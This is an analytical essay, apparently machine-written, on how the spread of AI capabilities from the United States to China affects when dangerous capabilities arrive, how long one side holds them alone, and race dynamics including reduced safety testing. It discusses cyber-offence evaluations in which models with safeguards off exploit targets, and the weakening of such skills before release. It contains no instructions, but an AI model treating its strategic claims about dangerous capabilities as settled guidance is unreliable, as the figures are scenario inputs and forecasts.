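# How the Spread of AI Capabilities Between Rival Great Powers Affects the Arrival of Dangerous Capabilities and the Risk of War

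## What capability diffusion is, and the four time spans it can change

According to the research organisation Epoch AI, every frontier AI model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. China stays that close partly through its own research and partly through know-how that spreads from the United States. The question is whether a faster spread makes dangerous AI arrive sooner, leaves anyone less time to prepare for it, or makes war between the two countries more or less likely.

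80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* makes the common claim that people should expect whatever worries them about the most powerful American AI today to come from China about six months later. This estimates when the second country will reach a capability but not when the first will, and much of the disagreement about diffusion is over the first country's timing.

### The terms

Capability diffusion is the spread of AI abilities from one state to another, by any route. The term covers only the part of a rival's progress that depends on the leader. Epoch AI lists three ways a developer with little computing power can gain on one with a lot: inventing better algorithms and improving its data faster, replicating the frontier labs' innovations, or using their models, for instance by training on text the models produced. Epoch was writing about companies, but the same distinction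 applies to states. Replicating the leader's innovations and using its models' outputs count as diffusion, but inventing an algorithm at home does not. Invention is also the only one of these routes that could let the laggard overtake the leader.

The economist Li Gan turns the split into an equation. In the simplest version, which Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses to explain the mechanism, the follower's progress each month is

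a + δG

where a is what the follower's own research adds, G is the capability gap (the difference in ability between the two sides' best systems at one date), and δ is the share of that gap that diffusion closes in a month. Faster diffusion means a larger δ. Diffusion is strong while the gap is wide, weakens as the follower approaches, and stops when the two are level, since there is then nothing left to copy.

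The gap is the difference in ability between the leader and its rival. The lag is the number of months between the date the leader reached some level of ability and the date the rival reached it. Catch-up time is the number of months the rival would need to draw level if the leader stopped today. In Gan's worked case, the rival has a lag of six months but a catch-up time of twelve, because most of its speed came from diffusion, which diminishes as the rival approaches a leader that has stopped. Both figures are inputs from a scenario, not measurements. In that scenario, two people who agree on every fact could still give figures for "the lead" that differ by a factor of two, if one means the lag and the other means catch-up time.

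A dangerous capability is an AI ability that could cause mass harm or upset the military balance. Examples include finding and exploiting software flaws at scale and helping to design biological weapons.

A near-peer is a rival whose military power is close enough to the leader's that the outcome of a war would be in doubt. The term doesn't cover AI, where a near-peer may be far behind and a militarily weak country may be level with the leader. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. Between nuclear powers, it depends heavily on second-strike capability, which means having nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, points out that the difficulty of detecting missile submarines is central to the deterrence of three NATO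 countries and Russia. An AI system that made these submarines much easier to find would therefore have a dangerous capability, even if it never harmed anyone directly.

### Four time spans

Someone who says that diffusion shortens "the interval to dangerous capabilities" could mean any of the following.

1. Time to first arrival: how long until any state has the capability.
2. Time to rival arrival: how long until the rival has it too.
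3. Period of sole possession: the stretch between those two dates, when only one of the rivals has it.
4. Preparation time: how long people have to make the capability safe or to build defences against it.

As long as the leader acquires the capability first, the rival's date equals the leader's date plus the period of sole possession. Preparation time is less simply related to these three quantities.

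The period of sole possession is the lag at the level of ability where the danger begins. It is harder to know than the lags analysts usually report, which look backwards. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), distinguishes how long ago the frontier was at the laggard's current level from how long the laggard will need to reach the present frontier. The first can be observed because both sides already have the ability in question. For a capability the rival still lacks, the second lag is the one that matters, and it has to be forecast from assumptions about computing power, talent and how much AI speeds up its own development.

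General ability can also be a poor guide to a particular dangerous capability. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, then the strongest Chinese model, which had come close to the American frontier on many published coding tests. One of their tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can develop a complete exploit from a known vulnerability, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Judging by published models, the United States was then in a period of sole possession of that ability.

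That September, Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). The models' existence on only one side was enough to prompt the warning, as Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

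The same round of testing shows why it can be hard to date a capability's arrival. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten, while the best American model did so in six or seven. Whether China had the capability in July 2026 depends on whether one success in ten counts. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important domain, has no discrete threshold at which arriving a week earlier gives one side supremacy, and that what matters is the size of the gap. A date like "month 24" is a simplification for when a system becomes reliable enough to matter, and reasonable people will disagree about when that is.

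Preparation time is the least settled of the four, because writers disagree about when it starts. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe a critical period from the first discovery of a dangerous capability to its spread to malicious actors. They note that discovery may come well after the capability arrives, since developers who test carelessly can miss what their own models can do. Toner's "adaptation buffer", in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, starts earlier, as soon as there is a clear forecast that a capability is coming. Better forecasting therefore lengthens the buffer even if nothing slows the spread.

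The deadline for preparation depends on the job. A leader that wants its own system to be safe has to finish before it builds or uses that system, so its deadline is the capability's first arrival. A country hardening its power grid against a rival's AI has until the rival has the capability. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this second kind of work adaptation, which it defines as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given capability. Adaptation can succeed without changing any arrival date, as long as the work is done in time.

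### One timeline, worked

Suppose that on present trends the leader reaches some dangerous capability at month 24 and the rival at month 31. The lag is seven months. Now let diffusion speed up until the lag is four. (In Gan's equation, with a leader moving at a constant speed faster than the follower's own research, the lag settles at a length inversely proportional to δ, so this takes a δ three quarters larger than before.)

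If the leader keeps to its original pace, the rival arrives at month 28. But the leader might race because the rival is now closer behind, arriving at month 21, with the rival following at month 25. Or it might invest less because others would copy its advantage within four months, arriving at month 27, with the rival at month 31. The last two columns of the table assume that a credible warning of the capability comes at month 18 in every case.

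| Case | Leader arrives | Rival arrives | Sole possession | Warning to first arrival | Warning to rival arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion | Month 24 | Month 31 | 7 months | 6 months | 13 months |
| Fast diffusion, leader unmoved | Month 24 | Month 28 | 4 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| Fast diffusion, leader races | Month 21 | Month 25 | 4 months | 3 months | 7 months |
| Fast diffusion, leader invests less | Month 27 | Month 31 | 4 months | 9 months | 13 months |

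The leader's period of sole possession shrinks from seven months to four whether it races or eases off. First arrival comes three months earlier if the leader races and three months later if it eases off. Faster diffusion brings the rival its dangerous capabilities sooner if the leader races or keeps its original pace. But if the leader delays by as much as the lag has shrunk, the rival gets them at month 31, the same month as it would have without faster diffusion.

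The table makes two simplifications. It keeps the lag at four months in all three fast cases, although Gan's equation implies that the lag grows somewhat when the leader speeds up and shrinks further when the leader slows down. It also fixes the warning at month 18, and the results depend heavily on this. If warning instead comes from watching the leader's progress, and so always arrives six months before the leader reaches the capability, all three fast cases leave ten months to prepare for the rival, and the slower leader's advantage in that column disappears.

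### Diffusion to a rival, diffusion to everyone, and adoption

The timeline concerns two states, but much of the writing on AI diffusion is about capabilities spreading to everyone, including terrorists and lone criminals, largely because costs fall. Pilz and colleagues give the example of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test, which cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They call this an access effect, in which more actors can afford a given ability as its price falls. The same efficiency gains also have a performance effect. They let the biggest spenders do more with their money, so the leaders can stay ahead even while their old capabilities spread.

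A great power can afford to train a given model before hobbyists can. Pilz and colleagues expect well-resourced actors, including authoritarian states, to train models much closer to the frontier than individuals can. Spread to states and spread to individuals also respond to different policies. Toner observes that export controls on chips are useless for stopping someone from putting together eight processors in a basement, but are a far more realistic way to limit how many actors can build the huge computing clusters that frontier models need. An argument that controls "do not work" may therefore be correct about individuals without applying to China.

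Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, can spread a capability to the rival and the rest of the world at the same time. If the leader publishes the parameters of a dangerous model, everyone gets it on the same day, and the leader has no period of sole possession. If the rival publishes its own model, the rest of the world gets the capability when the rival does. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, but that gap is between open and closed models, so it doesn't directly measure how far one government is behind another.

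A third matter is adoption, meaning whether a country's armed forces, agencies and firms use what its best systems can do. Several of the security officials whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed thought adoption was the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot assimilate AI to a man with a feast in front of him and his jaw wired shut. A leader that adopts a capability more slowly than its rival can lose its lead entirely. In the slow-diffusion case, if the leader's forces need twelve months to bring the capability into service and the rival's need only four, the rival fields it at month 35 and the leader at month 36, despite the rival's seven-month lag in the laboratory.

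Strong adoption, though, does not show that the lag is narrow. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that people in the American debate constantly confuse the gap in frontier capabilities with other areas they consider relevant to an "AI race", including signs of AI's real-world impact. As a result, China always seems to be catching up, whatever the benchmarks show.

### What the definitions settle, and what needs evidence

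Some claims about diffusion follow from arithmetic alone. The lag at the dangerous level is the period of sole possession, so shortening the lag shortens that period by the same amount. If the leader's date does not move, the rival also arrives earlier by that amount. Diffusion alone cannot put the rival ahead, because copying can at most bring it level with the leader. To overtake, the rival must do its own research. As long as the rival stays behind, diffusion can change the date of first arrival only by changing what the leader does.

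Whether the leader races or eases off is a question about behaviour, as is how it uses the time it has. A coherent case can be made for either racing or easing off. In a passage that Qian quotes, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. A longer lead may leave more room to slow down, but a government or company would not necessarily do so, or use the extra time for safety if it did.

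The claims about war follow even less directly from the definitions. Pruet and colleagues hold that a state is less likely to strike if it believes it has time to respond to a rival's AI, and that uncertainty about an imminent advantage makes preventive war attractive. A shorter lag could reassure the rival. Delaney suggests that China may see no need to attack American AI projects if it trusts itself to follow quickly. But a shorter lag might equally persuade the leader that it must use its advantage within four months.

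## How AI capabilities reach a rival, and how far behind China is

An American advance in AI can reach China through published papers, open-weight models, distillation, chips, theft, people changing jobs, or the news that something can be done. American law regulates chips in great detail but the other channels very little.

### Papers, weights and outputs

Anyone with enough chips and skilled staff can try a method described in a published paper. The details the paper omits, such as the training data, the failed runs and the engineering that keeps thousands of chips working together, slow them down. American export rules exempt published information, so a company's decision not to publish is the only limit on what spreads this way. The frontier companies now reveal little about how they train their best models.

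An open-weight model transfers far more, because the recipient gets the finished ability without a training run. But little capability currently moves from the United States to China this way. Epoch AI observes that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the most advanced American models are closed. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored about 140 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-5, a closed model OpenAI released two days later, scored 150. Alibaba had published a model scoring 145 the month before, so China already had a stronger model than gpt-oss-120b.

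In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created an export classification for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The classification never covered weights that a developer chooses to publish. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and formally rescinded it, including the classification, on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

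Distillation works even when a strong model's weights stay secret, because the copier only has to send it large numbers of prompts and train another model on the answers. scaling01 points out that using the stronger model to grade a weaker one's answers can count as distillation too. Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing distillation campaigns to Chinese labs, but nobody outside those labs knows how much they gained. Since about autumn 2025, Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular ranking that leans towards coding and office tasks. Heavy distillation would produce that pattern, but scaling01 lists several other possible explanations: following is easier than leading, labs can train for the skills that public tests measure, and the comparison picks out the two fastest-growing Chinese labs.

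Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, can pass on only what those answers contain. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was so much worse at hacking than at ordinary coding. Plausibly, American models refuse most requests for working exploits, so their answers contain plenty of good code but few attacks. If so, safeguards against misuse also slow the spread of the most dangerous skills to a rival state.

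The law does little about distillation. The chip rule of November 2026 comes closest, but addresses it only indirectly. According to Holland & Knight, the rule's preamble extends a licence requirement to chips bound for data centres whose customers supply AI models to Chinese companies. Otherwise, developers are mostly left to defend themselves, which they can do by closing suspicious accounts or withholding a model altogether. In late 2026, people Qian met in Washington were still asking for stricter measures against distillation.

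### Chips

Chips increase what a rival's own researchers can achieve (the *a* in Gan's equation) and let the rival use know-how it picks up elsewhere, but they don't provide that know-how themselves. A lab that knows exactly how OpenAI trained a model still needs the hardware to repeat the training run.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it loosened the restrictions in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, now reviews applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). It previously presumed that it would deny them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that the conditions include independent testing in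 the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive announced the halt on 17 November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), and the company has not explained it publicly. American policy hasn't changed, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that week that he didn't expect it to, according to IBTimes Australia's *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. Beijing is part of the obstacle because it restricts H200 imports to push Chinese companies towards domestic processors. Financial Express reports that around 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Several large Chinese internet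 companies had received about 10,000 each.

Chinese companies can also get computing power by smuggling chips or by renting them in third countries. Guidance from May 2026 reminded exporters that since 2023 they have needed a licence to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms (Quartz, 2026). The need for a reminder suggests that this requirement had not been working well. A new rule requires licences for the most advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. It followed reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling (*US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026).

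Its main change is a control on renting chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed. An H200 is rated at about 15,800 units, so the threshold is around 760 chips, far fewer than the 10,000 that single Chinese firms bought openly. A foreign data centre also needs authorisation if it later starts renting chips it has already installed to Chinese customers above the threshold, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The control's success depends on data centres knowing, and admitting, who their customers really are.

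### Theft, people and the knowledge that something is possible

Stolen weights would give the rival a model's full ability on the day of the theft. In Gan's equation, diffusion closes part of the gap each month, but a theft would close all of it at once. The thief would still need chips to run the model at scale, and would not learn from the weights how to build its successor. Export licensing was never much of a defence against theft, because thieves bypass it, so protection has to come from trade-secret law and the companies' own security.

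Staff who move to a rival lab take with them knowledge that is seldom published, including which promising ideas failed. Prominent returnees from the United States run Moonshot AI and lead AI research at Tencent. But Qian cites research finding that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of American salaries and have fewer chips for experiments. More talent still moves to the United States than to China, though the thirteen departures could matter a good deal, depending on who left. American export law can treat disclosing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, but it doesn't cover general research skill, and a scientist generally needs no licence to join a Chinese lab.

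The hardest channel to close is the knowledge that an approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first models that reason at length before answering, but did not publish the training method. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. DeepSeek had to do its own research, so copying can't explain all of that speed, but it already knew that the approach worked. Only secrecy about results would stop this knowledge from spreading, and companies that sell their models have to show what the models can do.

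### Why cheaper training does not close the gap by itself

Over time, developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. This helps the country that is ahead as well as the one that is behind, through two effects that Pilz and colleagues distinguish. The access effect reduces the spending on computing power needed to reach a given ability, which shifts the curve on a graph of ability against spending to the left. The performance effect increases the ability a developer can get for the same spending, which shifts the curve upwards. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had earlier described the same two shifts for training data.

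Pilz and colleagues consider three developers with large, medium and small budgets. The developer with the largest budget reaches a dangerous capability first. By the time efficiency gains let the second developer reach it, the same gains have made the first developer's AI substantially more capable.

Faster gains in training efficiency can shorten a rival's lag without reducing the leader's advantage in computing power. As an invented example, suppose efficiency triples every year and the leader spends three times as much as its rival. The rival then reaches each level of capability exactly a year after the leader. If efficiency instead rises ninefold every year, the lag falls to six months, but at any given time the leader still trains with three times the rival's effective computing power. This assumes that both sides get every efficiency improvement at the same time. If the leader keeps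 some of its methods secret, the rival falls further behind.

A shrinking lag is therefore weak evidence that the rival is about to overtake, since the lag can shrink simply because the whole field is moving faster.

### How far behind China is

Published estimates of China's lag run from about six weeks to eight months. The American government's estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within NIST. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reports the gap as a difference in scores rather than in time.

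| Estimate | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to late 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models, general ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, general ability | 4 months, or 8 index points |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, in The Decoder | Open models and the frontier | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |
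| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, on the Epoch index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, on the Artificial Analysis index | About 1.5 months |
| Stanford's AI Index, 2026 | Best American and best Chinese models | 2.7 per cent difference in score |

Some of the variation in estimates of China's lag comes from how the lag is calculated. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last day on which the best American model scored no higher, counting scores within a point as equal. It then averages the lags over all the days. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

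The result of that method depends on counting from "the last day". Suppose a Chinese model matched GPT-5 in late April 2026. Epoch's method would give a lag of five months, because it counts from when the leader moved past that level, and no clearly better American model appeared until Gemini 3 Pro in mid-November 2025. It would be equally correct to count from when the leader reached that level, which gives a lag of more than eight months, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025. CAISI fits trend lines to each country's models, but it also counts from the release date when it describes DeepSeek V4 Pro as similar to GPT-5, "released about 8 months ago".

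The same method largely explains why Epoch's measured lag for open-weight models is shorter than its index implies. The frontier score on the Epoch AI index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of eight points should equal a lag of almost seven months, yet Epoch measured four. The main reason is a lenient rule for ties. Epoch re-estimates the scores many times from resampled data, and counts an open model as caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of those runs. When Epoch required the open model to have the strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. Counting from the day the leader moved on probably explains most of the remaining difference.

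The choice of tests matters at least as much. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, two of them not public, and committed to the list before seeing any results. Its statistical model treats each AI system as a student sitting an exam:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI estimates every system's ability and every task's difficulty together, and gives each of the five fields equal weight. On the resulting scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives the American model about twelve times the odds. Yet the two look close on familiar public tests. On a set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 and GPT-5.5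 scored 78. CAISI found a lag of eight months, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied a lag of two.

Kimi K3 shows the same split. It came within about six weeks of the American frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, but on Epoch's advanced mathematics tests it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Both results are consistent with the lab having trained the model heavily on skills that customers notice.

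Stanford's 2.7 per cent is the least useful number in the table for this question. The zero point on scales like these is arbitrary, so percentages mean very little. Epoch's eight-point gap is about 5 per cent of a frontier score, while the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale is 37 per cent. Converting a percentage into months also requires knowing how fast the scores rise.

The measured gap between Chinese and American models can depend more on the date of the measurement than on its method. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, as Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports. In October its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out three points behind the best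 American model on the Artificial Analysis index, where open models had previously trailed by twelve, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 on that index, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports, against K3.1 Pro's 55. By early December EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the gap at 11 to 12 points. The gap had almost closed and then reopened within about six weeks, so a single measurement mostly reflects which side released a model most recently. Averages over many months are a better guide, and they put China between four and eight months behind.

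### One dangerous capability: the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview

General capability indexes cannot show when a particular danger arrived. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually skilled at exploiting software flaws, is a more direct test. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version from 24 February 2026. On 7 April the company announced the model and gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software.

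Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the best American models in July. It scored 32.2 per cent overall on ExploitBench and never gained full control of a target, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The testers did not name those models, so this is not a direct comparison with Mythos Preview. In the simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. NIST cautions that the network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

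The evidence from October is harder to interpret. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes Moonshot's announcement of the model as a frank account of how the company measured its ability to write exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. kv.by reports that K3 had solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks on Moonshot's internal test of recently discovered flaws in Linux and other widely used software. K3.1 Pro solved 90.5 per cent. It still solved 81 per cent after Moonshot removed the cybersecurity material from training, compared with 85.7 per cent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

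Those figures come from a different test, with different tasks, than the American 76.2. Without a score for Mythos Preview on the same test, they can't establish that K3.1 Pro matched it, but they do show a very large jump in three months. If it did, the lag was six and a half months from Mythos Preview's limited release, or eight from its first known internal use. In July, scaling01 had projected that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's general score, not its hacking ability, between 8 and 11 months after its release.

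Moonshot AI attributed the model's growing skill to cybersecurity material in its training data and to security tasks in the environments where the model practised. The company also used much more computing power for this stage of training than it had for K3, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. That looks more like home-grown progress than copying, so blocking distillation might not have stopped it, but a shortage of chips might have slowed it.

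The trimming also means that China has a more capable model than the public would get. Moonshot had already built a version that scored 90.5 per cent, but it intended to release the one that scored 81 per cent. By November OpenAI had a newer, specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser in testing. OpenAI offered it only to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS. If China caught up with Mythos Preview, America would still be the only country with whatever further capabilities newer models have.

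### Models that public tests miss

Public tests cover only the models that outsiders can access. Epoch AI warns that leading closed labs do not always release their most capable systems, which would make the true gap larger than its estimate. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Mythos Preview in February, but the public could not use a model of that class until Claude Fable 5 came out in June. An analyst relying on general releases would have dated the capability more than three months late. Chinese labs can hold models back too, so public tests may not always understate the gap.

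On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. No public index included those models, so none could have shown how far ahead they were. The companies withheld their methods and did not name the algorithms. Even so, every rival with a capable model learned from the statement that the weaknesses exist and that AI can find them.

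## Whether a closer rival makes the leader move faster

In the worked timeline, a closer rival brought the first dangerous capability forward if the leader raced, and delayed it if copying discouraged the leader from investing. Economists have studied both reactions for decades, mostly among firms competing for a patent, and have found reasons for each. Which one occurs depends heavily on how large the prize is and how much a small lead improves the chance of winning it.

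### Why a closer rival might speed the leader up

In a patent race, two firms pay for research and the first to finish takes the reward. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, modelled a race in which progress depends partly on luck. They found that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that effort rises as the gap between them narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, similarly found that in a two-stage race both firms step up their research if the follower draws level. Intuitively, effort is most valuable when it is likely to change who wins, and a firm that is far ahead will probably win anyway.

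If states behave like these firms, diffusion makes the first dangerous capability arrive sooner. But Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002) tested the Harris and Vickers model in the laboratory, and participants' investment mostly did not respond to the gap as predicted. Leaders invested no more than followers who were only moderately behind. Level competitors did invest more near the end of the race, but this may only reflect a general, unexplained tendency to invest more after making more progress.

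Governments have hurried after a rival's success. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, recount that President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority in the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States launched its own satellite less than four months later. The United States was the follower in that race, so the atomic bomb is a better example of a leader hurrying. The Americans were ahead of Germany but didn't know it, and a leader reacts to the gap it believes exists, which may be very different from the real one. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

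Diffusion could also speed up the leader without putting it under pressure, because researchers can build on each other's results. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, points out that any number of people can use the same code or algorithm at once, and that sharing saves developers from duplicating work. He thinks a lab that chooses to be more open about its basic research plausibly speeds up the whole field. But he warns that openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the race around the time advanced AI arrives. A developer might then be unable to win if it used any safety method that slowed it down.

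The leader gets this benefit only if the rival publishes something worth copying, so it gains nothing when the rival simply steals from it. Chinese labs do publish useful work. DeepSeek, for example, released R1's weights and explained how it had trained the model.

### Why copying might slow the leader down

Bostrom is less sure about the effect when openness is forced on developers, and calls it ambiguous overall. A company that cannot keep the profits from its ideas has less reason to pay for research. It still has some reason, because copying takes time and even a brief head start can be profitable. Companies also do research to keep up with the state of the art, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Distillation and theft resemble forced openness, because the leader has no say in either. Still, a four-month head start may be worth a lot to an AI company if its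 models would be out of date within a year anyway.

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues tried to reconcile the two effects in *Competition and Innovation* (2005). They compared British firms' patents between 1973 and 1994 with the level of competition in their industries, and found that innovation was highest at intermediate levels, forming an upside-down U on a graph. They argued that evenly matched firms earn little when competition is fierce, so each has a strong reason to get ahead. A laggard that caught up would also earn little, so it has less reason to try. As competition intensifies, more industries end up with a clear leader and a discouraged laggard, and innovation eventually falls.

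Aghion and colleagues assume that whenever a leader advances, its rival automatically copies the previous technology and stays one step behind. Because the leader can never widen the gap, diffusion removes its incentive to advance, and in their model it does no research at all. Their model fits AI poorly, because a more capable AI system is valuable in itself. A company can sell capabilities that no earlier system had, even if its lead over competitors is the same as last year.

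Aghion, Bechtold, Cassar and Herz tested the explanation in the laboratory in *On the Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (2018). Participants acted as firms and paid for a chance to move their technology up one step. The experimenters made competition fiercer by reducing the profit that two level firms could earn. Level participants then invested more and those behind invested less, particularly when the game was short. The result suggests that Americans level with China would try hard to get ahead if being level were bad enough. But the experimenters did not vary the size of the leader's lead, so the result gives little evidence of what Americans would do if their lead fell from seven months to four.

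A wide enough gap can end the race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg et al., 1983) found that a follower should drop out if the leader can ensure it stays ahead. Even a follower whose chances are nearly as good as the leader's competes only if it has some way to overtake the leader. Copying cannot put China ahead, but it could keep China close enough to take the lead with one breakthrough of its own, and so keep both countries in the race. China is four to eight months behind and shows no sign of giving up, and it has many reasons to want better AI even if it never takes the lead.

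### How much three months of lead are worth

Whether a closer rival makes the leader move faster depends on how much a small lead affects who wins. Gan (2026) models American AI companies competing for a commercial prize in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds of winning by the same factor, which Gan sets at about 1.08, so a one-year head start multiplies them by about 2.5.

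The table applies his formula to two contestants, using the seven- and four-month leads from the worked timeline. The lower two rows use a much larger factor, chosen for illustration.

| Effect of each month on the odds | Leader's lead | Chance of winning | Gain from one more month of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies them by 1.08 | 7 months | 63% | 1.7 points |
| Multiplies them by 1.08 | 4 months | 57% | 1.8 points |
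| Multiplies them by 2.7 | 7 months | 99.9% | 0.06 points |
| Multiplies them by 2.7 | 4 months | 98.2% | 1.1 points |

With Gan's factor, losing three months of lead hardly changes the value of another month, so the leader has little reason to speed up. If each month of lead instead nearly triples the odds, another month is worth about twenty times as much to a leader four months ahead as to one seven months ahead. Nobody has measured this factor for companies, let alone for states. Gan chose his so that three racing companies would put half their computing power into research.

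### Less care as well as more speed

A leader that is already using all its chips can still save time by testing less. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work on this problem starts from. The teams in the model could be companies or countries. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first.

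A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader's capability is 1.2, the rival's is 0.8, enmity is 0.8, and both sides know all this. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − 0.4. That is also its expected payoff from winning, since a success is worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it can expect 0.2s. The leader therefore avoids a challenge as long as

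0.2s ≥ s − 0.4, which means s ≤ 0.5.

In general, the leader's safety equals the gap divided by enmity, with a maximum of 1. The next table keeps the leader's capability at 1.2 and varies the other two numbers.

| Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.7 |
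| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% | 0.2 |

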